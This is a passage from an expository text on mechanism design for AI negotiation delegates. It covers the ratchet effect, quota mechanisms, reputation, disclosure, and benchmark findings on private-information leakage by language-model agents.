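The price has to be 6 or less with one later week and 2 or less with two. With three, the seller would have to pay the buyer 2 to take the hour. But a low-value buyer would also accept these prices, so the seller no longer learns anything from an acceptance. Impatience helps a little. If the buyer values each week's gain at 90% of the previous week's, the limit with one later week rises to 6.40, and a price between 6 and 6.40 separates the two kinds of buyer. With two later weeks, the limit is only 3.16, so the seller again learns nothing.

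Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses it in planned economies, where firms underproduce because a good year would lead the planner to set tougher targets. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies it between a buyer and a seller, whose trades gradually reveal what the buyer is willing to pay. Even a delegate that never states its principal's limit can have a reason to refuse a good price, because accepting it could reveal information about that limit.

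Revealing an ordering can be less dangerous than revealing a reservation value. Suppose Ben's delegate honestly reports his ordering of the three machines, and Ada's delegate then tells the fixed-pie lie in every later round. Ben gets 4 points in the first round and 3 in each later one. If neither side had disclosed anything and they had halved every machine, he would have received 3 points in every round, so he is still one point ahead. A buyer who reveals its limit, by contrast, can lose the whole gain from every later trade.

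### Promising not to use past disclosures

The seller could remove the buyer's reason to hide its value by promising to charge the same price every week, whatever it learns. Suppose 70% of buyers have a value of 10, and there are ten weeks. A seller that can commit to a price of 10 earns 70 on average. Without that commitment, the seller does best to charge 6 for nine weeks and 10 in the last, which earns 61.

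The seller gains from this promise, but the two sides together lose, because buyers with a value of 6 never trade. A designer who cares about both sides would prefer a binding price of 6, at which everyone trades. Buyers have no reason to hide their values when the price doesn't depend on their past behaviour.

Such promises are hard to believe. Once a buyer has refused a price of 10, both sides would gain from a price cut, just as they would from the sale that Myerson's mediator has to refuse. But a high-value buyer that expects the cut will also refuse to pay 10. Hart and Tirole therefore consider long-term contracts that the parties can't rule out renegotiating. Such a contract can protect an honest buyer from a price rise, because the buyer can insist on the agreed terms, but it can't stop both sides from agreeing to a lower price.

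Fixing the terms of later rounds before anyone discloses anything is more credible than offering to erase the memory of the seller's AI delegate after each round, because a court or a program can compare the price charged with the price agreed. If an operator offered to erase the delegate's memory, the buyer could not easily check that the seller had kept no copy of the conversation, and the seller's accounts would still show what the buyer had paid.

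### A quota on claims

In the machine-rental example, the buyer's value never changes. Many preferences do change from round to round, and there the designer can use a method from Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the designer estimates how often each principal will have each possible preference.
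2. Multiplying these frequencies by the number of rounds gives each delegate a quota for each claim.
3. In every round, each delegate makes one claim, but it can't make a claim whose quota it has used up.
4. A program applies the chosen rule as if every claim were true.

The program only has to count claims, not check whether they are true, because a delegate that makes a false claim now uses up one it may need later.

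Suppose Ada and Ben both want the same machine every week for ten weeks. Each week, having it is worth 2 points to a principal with a strong preference and 1 point to one with a weak preference. The two preferences are equally likely. The machine goes to the side that claims the stronger preference, and a coin toss breaks ties.

Without a quota, both delegates should always claim a strong preference. Each side then expects 7.5 points over ten weeks, compared with 8.75 if both are honest. If only one lies, the liar expects 11.25 points and the honest side expects 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the game of Chicken that arose from copied orderings.

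Now suppose each delegate has to make exactly five strong claims and five weak ones. A strong claim raises Ada's chance of getting the machine from 0 to 1/2 if Ben's delegate also makes a strong claim, and from 1/2 to 1 if it makes a weak one. Either way, this gain of 1/2 is worth 1 point in a week when Ada has a strong preference and half a point in a week when she has a weak one.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
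|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's true preference | strong | weak | strong | strong | weak | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak |
| Honest claims | strong | weak | strong | strong | weak | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak |
| Five strong claims at once | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |

If Ben's delegate claims a strong preference half the time, honest claims earn Ada 8.75 points on average. If her delegate instead uses all its strong claims in the first five weeks, it gains half a point in each of weeks 2 and 5 but loses a full point in each of weeks 7 and 9, so her expected total falls to 7.75.

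Ada will have exactly five strong weeks only about a quarter of the time. If she has six, her delegate has to call one of them weak. On average, the quota forces 1.2 false claims in ten weeks. With these false claims, each side expects about 8.4 points, so the quota keeps roughly three-quarters of the gain from full honesty. The share of claims that have to be false falls from 12% over ten weeks to 4% over 100 and about 1% over 1,000.

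### Why honesty pays under a quota

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version of this result for rules that are efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would give one side a higher expected payoff without lowering another's. Suppose a delegate could gain by swapping its claims between two rounds. The other side would see the same mix of claims as before and lose nothing on average. Building the swap into the rule would then help one side without hurting the other, so the original rule could not have been efficient.

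Suppose the seller in Myerson's pricing example now has a value of $0 or $80 that changes independently from round to round, and it has to claim each value half the time. Claiming $80 when its value is $0 still earns it an extra $15 on average. But it then has to claim $0 in some round when its value is $80 and sell for $10 or $50, which turns an expected profit of $5 into an expected loss of $50. Together, the two false claims leave it $40 worse off on average.

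The quota works here only if the seller can't refuse those loss-making sales. If the seller can refuse in each round, the second false claim costs it only $5, and it gains $10 overall. Jackson and Sonnenschein warn about this kind of manipulation. In their version for parties who are free to leave, each side decides once, after all the claims have been made, whether to accept every outcome or none. That suits a batch of decisions made together, but in weekly negotiations the principals would have to commit in advance to some deals they will regret.

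With enough rounds, being as honest as the quota allows gives a party close to its target payoff even if the others behave badly. Every equilibrium also approaches the same payoffs, so the designer needn't worry that the parties will settle on a bad one. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen a bound in the definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds.

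With three or more parties, a group could coordinate its claims against someone else. Jackson and Sonnenschein's program tests whether the group's claims are related to another party's claims in a way that would be rare among honest reports, and replaces suspicious claims with random ones. A market in which many delegates run on the same model would need a similar test.

### When the quota's assumptions fail

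The method assumes many rounds. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate how many. If a doctor has to divide three medications among 200 patients according to a quota, at most 10% of the patients can expect to receive the wrong one. In general, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

Σ (mᵢ − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K)

where K is the number of rounds, mᵢ is the number of different preferences party i might have, and the sum runs over the parties. For two delegates who can claim only "strong" or "weak", 100 rounds guarantee an error of at most 10%. If they report full orderings of three machines, each has six possible claims, and the same guarantee takes 12,500 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and some problems need fewer rounds. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for two-party bargaining in which the losses shrink exponentially as rounds are added.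 Still, a designer with a few dozen rounds should probably put a quota on one or two simple claims and not on whole orderings.

A quota that a delegate could meet with one lie can also lead it to tell several. Suppose a delegate must claim each of four levels of need once over four rounds, and its principal's true needs are 1, 1, 2 and 3. It could meet the quota with one lie by claiming level 4 in one of the rounds where the need is 1. But it does better to claim level 4 where the need is 3, level 3 where it is 2, and level 2 in one of the remaining rounds. Three of its four claims are then false, which Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies".

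The designer also has to know how often each preference occurs. If Ada has a strong preference in 70% of weeks and the quota allows 50%, her delegate will misreport in about 20% of weeks, however long the series lasts. Small errors in the quota do limited harm. In Ball and Kattwinkel's medical example with many patients, setting the quota for one of the three drugs one percentage point too low leads to the wrong prescription for fewer than 2% of patients.

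A more serious problem is that the best source for the frequencies may be the principals themselves. A principal could get a larger quota by saying it cares strongly about almost everything, so the rule may only lead principals to lie earlier, when the quotas are set. Using records from before the protocol existed is safer, and so is giving both sides the same quota.

If money can change hands, charging a fee for each strong claim avoids the problem. In Ada and Ben's example, a strong claim is worth 1 point in a strong week and half a point in a weak one. If a delegate has to pay the equivalent of 0.75 points for each strong claim, honesty is best every week, and the designer doesn't need to know how many strong weeks there will be.

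Without money, each delegate could receive a fixed number of points to spread over the decisions. Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, shows that every strategy-proof rule for a set of linked yes-or-no decisions is equivalent to a system of this kind. Such a rule doesn't rely on known frequencies, but it can respond only to how much a party cares about one decision compared with another. If everything matters twice as much to Ada this year, her delegate would still spread her points the same way. Hortala-Vallve also proves that no strategy-proof rule can take account of strength of preference and still always choose an option that everyone prefers. Points spent on a decision where both sides agree would be wasted, so a delegate that expected agreement would understate its interest there.

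The rounds have to be independent as well. If an urgent project gives Ada strong preferences for six weeks in a row, her delegate may run out of strong claims halfway through. Researchers have adapted quotas to preferences that persist, for example by rejecting sequences of reports that an honest party would rarely produce. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that these methods need precise knowledge of how preferences change over time. A quota can't help with the buyer whose value is always 10 or always 6, because it would force even an honest buyer with a permanent value of 10 to claim 6 in some weeks.

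Finally, the parties have to care enough about later rounds. If Ada's principal values each week at 90% of the one before, a point seven weeks from now is worth about 0.48 today. Her delegate would then rather gain half a point by lying now than save the claim for a strong week that far away.

### A laboratory test

Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?*, had people play the game in the weekly example for 40 rounds and paid them 30 pence for each win with a weak preference and 60 pence for each win with a strong one. Some players had a quota of 20 strong claims. Others had no quota but had the same partner throughout, could see everyone's past claims, or could choose their partners.

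| Set-up | Weak preferences reported honestly | Strong preferences reported honestly | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random partner each round | 7% | 97% | 52% |
| New random partner each round, with the quota | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Same partner throughout | 12% | 98% | 55% |
| Same partner, true preferences shown after each round | 6% | 99% | 52% |
| Same partner, four decisions per round | 19% | 92% | 57% |
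| Random partners in a group of four, past claims visible | 13% | 98% | 56% |
| Chosen partners in a group of four, past claims visible | 31% | 94% | 62% |

Efficiency is 100% if everyone is honest and 50% if everyone always claims a strong preference. The quota did far better than any other set-up, although only 24 people played under it. Players who were as honest as the quota allowed would have averaged about 94%. Some fell short because they saved their strong claims for later, worried that they would run out.

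Repetition alone had almost no effect. Players could have followed an informal quota and punished partners who exceeded it, but they had no way to discuss one. Showing them each other's true preferences after every round didn't help either. Some players responded to a single lie by exaggerating for the rest of the game. Players also tended to overestimate their own honesty and underestimate their partners'.

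Choosing partners helped because two players who understood the benefits of honesty could find each other. Leaving a partner was also a clear punishment, whereas a strong claim made in retaliation looks just like an honest one. The published version, *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2012), reports the same pattern.

Language-model delegates might do better without a formal quota, because they can propose a limit in one message and keep an exact count, but they might also be just as unforgiving. Running the same game with delegates that can talk and remember would be an easy way to find out. Still, when the preferences fit the quota's assumptions, a designer has little reason to depend on an informal agreement, because a program that counts claims is so simple.

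### Reputation and punishment

Where a quota doesn't fit, for example because preferences persist, the threat of losing future cooperation may still deter lies. In Ada and Ben's weekly game, Ada gains half a point if her delegate claims a strong preference in a week when hers is weak. If Ben's delegate notices and both sides exaggerate from then on, Ada loses 1/8 of a point per week. The punishment therefore has to last more than four weeks to deter the lie, so it can't deter lies near the end of a series with a known last week.

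Ben's delegate also has to notice the lie. It sees only Ada's claims, not her true preferences, so it has to judge her by how often she claims a strong preference. Suppose it punishes her after eight or more strong claims in ten weeks. An honest delegate would reach eight by chance about 5% of the time and be punished anyway. A test of this kind works like a loose quota, because a liar could make seven strong claims in every ten weeks, two more than the honest average, without ever being punished.

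An honest delegate can also fail the test because its principal's circumstances have changed. If Ada's firm wins a large contract and now has a strong preference in 80% of weeks, her honest delegate will fail about two times in three. The same problem arises with orderings. If Ben's ordering really changes from C, B, A to A, B, C, his delegate's honest report will be identical to Ada's ordering, as in the fixed-pie lie.

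Better evidence would make punishment fairer. Usage logs could show that Ada's firm left a machine idle after claiming to need it urgently, although an idle machine might just mean that her plans changed. A protocol could instead let a delegate announce a lasting change in its principal's needs in advance, in exchange for giving up something such as priority on another machine. A principal whose needs had really changed would be more willing to make that trade than one that was pretending.

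A firm can escape punishment by replacing its delegate, which takes minutes, or by having the same delegate return under another name. If the others trust every newcomer, the delegate can lie, change its name and lie again. They could refuse to cooperate with newcomers for a while, but in the weekly game, cancelling the gain from one false claim would take four weeks of exaggeration on both sides. Every honest newcomer would lose half a point in the same way.

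The record should attach to the principal instead of the delegate, so that replacing the delegate doesn't erase it. The protocol could require a verified legal identity or a deposit that the principal forfeits if it abandons its record. Quotas should also attach to the principal, since a firm could otherwise double its allowance of strong claims by registering two delegates as separate participants. But the principal's record is a poor guide to a new delegate's behaviour. A firm that replaces a careless model with a reliable one will keep a bad reputation for a while, and a firm with a good reputation might switch to a delegate that lies. The other side should therefore know when the model or its instructions have changed, even though the principal's record and remaining quota carry over.

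### How experience changes what people ask for

Punishment can also backfire through the principal. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people which negotiating tactics they would allow, including deceptive ones such as misrepresenting interests, withholding information and using negative emotions to manipulate the other side.

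In a survey of 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent approved of deception slightly more than those who imagined negotiating themselves (4.17 against 3.86 on a seven-point scale). Earlier research had suggested that people behave more fairly when they act through an agent. More experienced negotiators approved of deception more, but only when they imagined negotiating themselves. In a second survey, of 173 people, Mell and colleagues found that bad experiences were associated with greater approval of deception, after controlling for how much experience people had.

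The third study tested whether the experience of negotiating causes people to change their agents' tactics. Participants set the tactics for an agent that would negotiate for them, spent ten minutes negotiating with what was supposedly someone else's agent, and could then revise their instructions. Those who had faced a tough bargainer became more willing to let their own agent deceive, even though their opponent hadn't used deception. Whether the opposing agent spoke nicely or nastily made no significant difference.

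Mell and colleagues didn't study repeated negotiations between the same parties, but their result suggests a risk for protocols that punish lies with tough terms. If the other side mistakes a change in an honest principal's needs for a lie, and the principal gets a bad deal as a result, it may tell its delegate to start lying. The protocol should therefore give the principal the reason for any penalty and say when the penalty will end.

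People also have a reason not to lie even if they won't be caught. *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?*, by Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray, reports four studies in which undetected lies helped negotiators get better deals but left them feeling guilty and less satisfied with the negotiation. Those who lied were less likely to choose the same counterpart again, and less satisfied when they did negotiate with that counterpart again. Larger incentives increased the guilt, and people felt guilty even when someone else had ordered them to lie.

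When a firm sends a human negotiator, that person's guilt about lying therefore provides some restraint. Using an AI delegate may remove it. The principal may never learn about the lie, and Van Zant and colleagues measured guilt in the people who lied, not in those who gave the orders. A language model may write that it regrets a lie, but this needn't change what it does next, especially if it doesn't remember the previous round. Its honesty depends on its training and instructions, and the small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became less honest. A designer should not rely on guilt to protect later rounds, and should use a rule such as a quota or a fee, so that a false claim has a downside for the principal even if nobody detects it.

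## Deciding how much of an ordering to disclose

A protocol designer doesn't have to make delegates disclose a principal's whole ordering. To decide how much to require, the designer can compare how much information each kind of disclosure reveals with how much it improves the agreement.

### Counting what a delegate reveals

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three issues can be ordered in six ways, so if all orderings are equally likely, a full ordering contains log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A full ordering of five issues contains about 6.9 bits, and one of ten issues about 21.8. The answer to a comparison such as "does Ben prefer C to A?" provides at most one bit, so nobody can be sure of learning a five-issue ordering in fewer than seven comparisons.

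Suppose Ben's delegate answers honestly that he prefers C to A. This rules out three of his six possible orderings and leaves C, B, A; C, A, B; and B, C, A. If the delegate then says that he prefers C to B, two orderings remain, and a comparison between A and B settles which one is his.

Negotiating over an offer can reveal as much about preferences as answering a direct question. Suppose the two sides would otherwise split every machine equally, and Ada's delegate offers her half of C for Ben's half of A. Ben gains only if he values C more than A. If his delegate accepts, Ada's delegate learns that he does, just as it would have by asking.

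How much the final agreement reveals depends on the rule. It reveals Ben's whole ordering (2.6 bits) under the equal-points rule, but only that he ranks C first (1.6 bits) under turn-taking.

### Asking for less than the full ordering

Two simple protocols show what partial disclosure can achieve. In the first, a program picks two issues at random and asks each delegate which one its principal prefers. If the answers differ, each side gets all of the issue it prefers and they split the rest equally; otherwise they split everything equally. In the second, each delegate names only its principal's first choice. If the first choices differ, each side gets all of its first choice and they split the rest equally. With three machines, the second protocol gives the same result as taking turns.

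The table gives each side's average points when both are honest and all orderings are equally likely.

| What each side discloses | Three issues: bits | Three issues: points | Five issues: bits | Five issues: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |
| One comparison | 1 | 3.33 | 1 | 8 |
| First choice | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Full ordering | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.9 | At most 9.5 |

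With three machines, disclosing the first bit adds a third of a point, while going from first choices to full orderings takes another bit and adds only a tenth of a point. With five issues, disclosing only first choices achieves at least half of the possible gain with a third of the information. Honesty is always best under both partial protocols, whereas the equal-points rule sometimes rewards lying. But disclosing only first choices misses more trades as the number of issues grows.

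Delegates can also compare one pair at a time and stop once they have found a good trade. If Ada's and Ben's delegates happen to start with A and C, they find the best split after one comparison, but they can't yet be sure it is the best. Ben's ordering might have been C, A, B, in which case the same split would give him only 3.5 points, while the equal-points rule would give each side 3.8.

Stopping early also limits how much a delegate can lose to a partner that takes an answer and then leaves. As with full orderings, the protocol should collect both answers before showing either, so neither delegate can copy the other.

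A disclosure that reveals less information can be more useful to a liar, so a designer can't judge its potential harm by counting bits. Suppose Ada's delegate has one fact about Ben from an earlier negotiation, and a program now applies the equal-points rule with the halving instruction. If the fact is that Ben ranks C first, he is equally likely to rank A second or last, and no false ordering gains Ada points on average. If the fact is only that he prefers C to A, which reveals less, he ranks A last in two of the three orderings still possible. Overstating machine B then gains Ada about 0.03 points on average. A designer can find such cases by searching for the best lie given each fact that the protocol might reveal.

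### Making offers without stating preferences

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, delegates build a contract one attribute at a time, and a branch opens once both have proposed it. Their worked example can be read as a contract with three optional clauses, X, Y and Z. The buyer's first choice is all three clauses, then X and Z, then Z alone. The supplier's first choice is X alone, then no clauses, then Z alone, then X and Z.

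1. Both delegates propose including X, and that branch opens.
2. The buyer's delegate proposes adding Y, while the supplier's proposes leaving it out. Nothing opens.
3. The buyer's delegate now proposes leaving Y out, and that branch opens. The supplier's delegate proposes a contract without X.
4. The buyer's delegate proposes adding Z, while the supplier's proposes leaving it out.
5. The supplier's delegate accepts Z, which completes a contract with X and Z. In the same round, the buyer's delegate proposes a contract without X, as the supplier's delegate had done earlier.

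Both sides have now been willing to drop X, so the buyer's delegate has to name its favourite contract without X, which is Z alone. The supplier prefers Z alone to X and Z together, so its delegate adds Z alone to the list. A random draw then picks one of the two contracts, both of which are efficient.

Each delegate can infer something about the other's hidden proposals from when the branches open. The contract with Z is complete one round after the buyer's delegate proposes it, so the buyer's delegate learns that the supplier's delegate proposed something else first. In a later phase, each delegate must also show the other any remaining contracts that it considers as good as the provisional agreement or can't compare with it.

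The search is short. In simulations with ten yes-or-no clauses, which allow 1,024 possible contracts, each agent considered about 16 contracts over 18 rounds. With 100 clauses, each agent considered about 155 contracts over 168 rounds.

The proof that the result is efficient assumes that each delegate always proposes the branch containing its best remaining contract. Li and colleagues don't show that this strategy is best for the delegate's principal, and Gibbard's theorem rules out a strategy that is always best. A delegate might do better by repeatedly conceding slowly and waiting for the other side to give way. The paper also leaves open whether the outcome is fair.

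### What delegates reveal without being asked

So far, delegates have disclosed only what the protocol requires, but language models tend to reveal more in free conversation. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiation tasks for three to seven agents, such as agreeing on how to fund a renewable energy project. Each agent held private facts that mattered to the task. In one condition, the researchers told the agents which facts to keep secret and the penalty for leaking them. In the other, the agents had to work out for themselves which facts were sensitive.

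A GPT-5 judge then read each transcript and decided whether someone could infer each private fact from it. It counted a fact as fully leaked if it was stated outright and partly leaked if there was only a revealing hint. The table gives the percentages of private facts fully and partly leaked.

| Model | Not told: partly | Not told: fully | Told to keep secret: partly | Told to keep secret: fully |
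|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.0 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.0 | 11.0 | 40.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 8.0 |

Instructions helped GPT-5 most, cutting its total leakage from 35.1% to 25.0%. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 35.1% as the figure with instructions.) They barely changed how often Claude Opus 4.1 stated a secret outright. For every model, most of the leakage came through hints, which a filter that blocks exact statements would miss. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had often leaked much of their information by the second or third round.

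Some of these leaks may have helped the principals. Juneja and colleagues designed the tasks to be solvable if everyone knew the private facts, and proposals tended to meet more of the requirements when agents leaked more. But the agents rarely all agreed on a proposal. GPT-4 agents did so most often, in 13.5% of tasks without secrecy instructions and 9.2% with them. All these models are at least a year old, and the judge can make mistakes, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that simply telling a delegate to keep a secret has a weak effect.

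### When silence makes the agreement worse

A delegate can also say too little. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied five scheduling assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots. They had to arrange five meetings in sequence, each for three of the five people. Moving an existing appointment carried a penalty, which in half of the 90 tasks was much larger for some appointments than for others.

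The researchers measured *excess cost*, the disruption to a person's calendar beyond what the best possible schedule would have caused. They also measured how unevenly this burden fell on the group. For comparison, they ran simple programs that disclosed fixed amounts of information. These are the results for the tasks with varied costs:

| What the programs disclosed | Meetings arranged | Excess cost | Unevenness |
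|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Scores for up to 12 proposed slots at a time | 99% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Scores for up to 2 proposed slots at a time | 49% | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| A yes or no for one slot at a time | 63% | 3.64 | 1.38 |

The yes-or-no program did badly partly because it took the first slot that everyone could make, without looking for a less disruptive one. But a delegate that receives only a "yes" also can't tell whether the other person is free or would have to cancel something important. Orderings have the same problem. Ben's delegate may learn that Ada wants machine B without learning that she would readily take A instead.

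Zou and colleagues then tested seven language models in mixed groups. They estimated leakage by asking each agent after every round how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counting only changes towards the truth. A separate judge that read the messages found more leakage, so these figures are probably too low. Four of the models show the range in the tasks with varied costs:

| Model | Meetings arranged | Excess cost | Unevenness | Leakage, in slots |
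|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4 Mini protected its users' calendars well but had by far the highest excess cost. It proposed slots and stated its availability about as often as the other models, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often (6.3% against 29.2%). The other agents therefore had little information about which slots would disrupt its user's schedule. Excess cost counts disruption to the agent's own user, so that user was worse off when the agent left out this information.

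Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest excess cost, so protecting privacy doesn't have to raise excess cost. The outcome depends on which facts a delegate withholds. A scheduling protocol could require delegates to give a rough cost for each proposed slot and forbid them from giving the reason for it. However, the leakage measure understates what these cost reports reveal, because it records what others learn about whether a slot is occupied but not about the cost of clearing it.

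The first speaker in a meeting also leaked more slots on average than later speakers (4.7 compared with 3.8) and got no clear benefit in cost. This is another reason to collect reports at the same time. Zou and colleagues assume that agents tell the truth, so their results don't show how much a delegate could gain by exaggerating its costs.

### What a shopper's behaviour reveals

A delegate can reveal its principal's reservation value even if nobody has told it the number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer agent discuss wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had a dollar budget and strict instructions to keep it confidential. In the other half, it had only a description of its customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home stereo. The researchers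 had assigned each description a target budget between $50 and $500, which the buyer agent didn't see.

Another agent read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. When the budget was confidential, its average estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of the true budget, but with a description it rose by a dollar. The average estimate was $88 for the graduate student and $510 for the audiophile.

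Alavi and Nozari tried two ways of removing the clues. First, they rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, and the slope fell from 1.00 to 0.85. Then they took the original conversations and deleted every detail that identified the customer, such as a job or hobby. The slope was still 0.93, because the buyer agent's questions revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. For example, an agent shopping for a student asks whether a $40 upgrade is worth it, and one shopping for an audiophile asks about lossless sound.

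The researchers conclude that instructions to the delegate can't stop this leakage, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never asked an agent with a customer description to hide its customer's price sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, and one copy of a model may be unusually good at interpreting another. The experiment measured estimates of what customers would pay, not the prices a seller would go on to charge, and the targets for those estimates were the researchers' own guesses.

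Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences, none of which they tested: an intermediary that turns the description into a generic request, descriptions that vary from one session to the next, and pooled purchasing that hides which customer is behind a request. Their comparison also supports a simpler precaution, in which the principal gives its delegate a limit and a list of required features but no personal background.

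### Whether the other side can profit from what it learns

Leaked preferences cost a principal money only if someone uses them. Cosentino and colleagues tested this in negotiations over ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Before some negotiations, they gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. They scored each deal separately for each side, from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal contract).

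Giving the seller the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. Its average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller tended to use the information to please the buyer without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side cared about price.

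When both sides had the information, their deals were closer to efficient, but in one set of 200 negotiations the failure rate rose from 5% to 13%. With failures scored as zero for both sides, their combined score fell slightly, from about 1.05 to 1.01. These agents therefore gained little from full disclosure, even though neither side exploited it well.

*PrefBench* provides similar evidence. In it, Lei (2026) had language models sell customised vehicles to simulated buyers whose public descriptions they could read. The models closed more than 99% of the deals, but even the best earned only slightly more than a seller that acted at random. A simple program with a fixed pattern of concessions earned far more, so a delegate could have increased its profit by handing its pricing to such a program.

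Training is also removing some of this weakness. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used reinforcement learning to train sellers in the same kind of bargaining over many terms. On a scale where 1 is the seller's ideal contract, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.53 before training and 0.60 after. In the same role, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.50. The trained seller usually opened by naming favourable values for several terms at once, which would exploit untrained agents' tendency to stay close to the first offer. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether this opening caused the gain.

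Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling, and it matched or beat much larger GPT models. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price 3% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. Predicting the other side's next move was associated with better results, but inferring its preferences wasn't, which fits what Cosentino and colleagues found.

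Neither training study gave its agents the other side's ordering, so neither directly shows that trained delegates would exploit it. Repeating the car negotiations with trained sellers would settle the question. A designer shouldn't wait for the answer, because even a poor bargainer can run the search described earlier for the best lie if it has the other side's full ordering.

### Reading a limit from a series of offers

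A delegate that states nothing and hides its principal's circumstances still has to make offers. In the car negotiations, agents given no information about the other side's priorities guessed them better than chance from the conversation. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) made such estimates more accurate by combining a language model's reading of what agents said with a program that updates the probability of each possible preference. Encrypting the principal's limit can't prevent these inferences, because the other side has to be able to read the offers.

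Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studied the problem for a price and proposed adding random noise to the offers. The starting point is a common concession formula:

offer in round t = o₁ + (θ − o₁) × (t/T)^α

Here o₁ is the opening position, θ is the secret limit, T is the number of rounds, and α sets how quickly the delegate concedes. Suppose a buyer's opening position is $700, its limit is $1,000, there are three rounds, and α is 1. The offers are then $800, $900 and $1,000. An observer who knows the formula can work out the limit from the first two offers, and the third offer is the limit itself.

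Rani's delegate adds a random amount to each offer, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation

σₜ = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β

The noise is largest at the start and shrinks towards the end, so it doesn't disrupt a deal that is close. A larger β makes the noise shrink faster. If a noisy offer would exceed the secret limit, the delegate cuts it back to the limit.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of program to guess the limit. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300 (5% of the range).

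| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 97.0% | 90.4% |

Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time, so the noisy offers still leaked a lot of information. Negotiations also took about 43% longer. The agreed price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the limit, which the paper counts as a benefit, but this is a worse deal for a buyer with a maximum budget.

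### Testing the privacy guarantee

Rani also offers a mathematical guarantee based on *differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn about a secret from a randomised output. For any two limits θ and θ′ that are close enough to count as neighbours, and any set S of possible offer sequences, it requires

Pr[offers in S, given θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[offers in S, given θ′] + δ

If ε and δ are small, the two limits produce almost the same offers, so an observer can't tell them apart. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows.

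The first difficulty is that the noise schedule falls to zero in the last round, when t equals T, which makes ε infinite. Rani avoids this in the experiments by keeping the standard deviation at 0.05 or more, on a scale where the whole range of limits is 1. The paper calculates ε by adding up 1/σₜ over the rounds. With three rounds and σ_max at 0.25, that makes at least 4 + 4 + 20 = 28. With ε = 28, one limit could make a sequence of offers more than a trillion times as likely as another limit would, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and relies instead on the measured fall in correct guesses.

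Cutting offers back to the secret limit is a more practical weakness. By the last round, the concession formula has reached the limit, so the noise pushes about half of the offers above it. The delegate cuts these back to exactly the limit, and most of the other last-round offers fall just below it. An attacker who takes the last offer as the limit would be within $300 of it about 84% of the time, if the noise and the limits are on the same scale, as they appear to be. That is as accurate as the trained programs were without noise. A counterparty could exploit this by refusing every offer until the last round.

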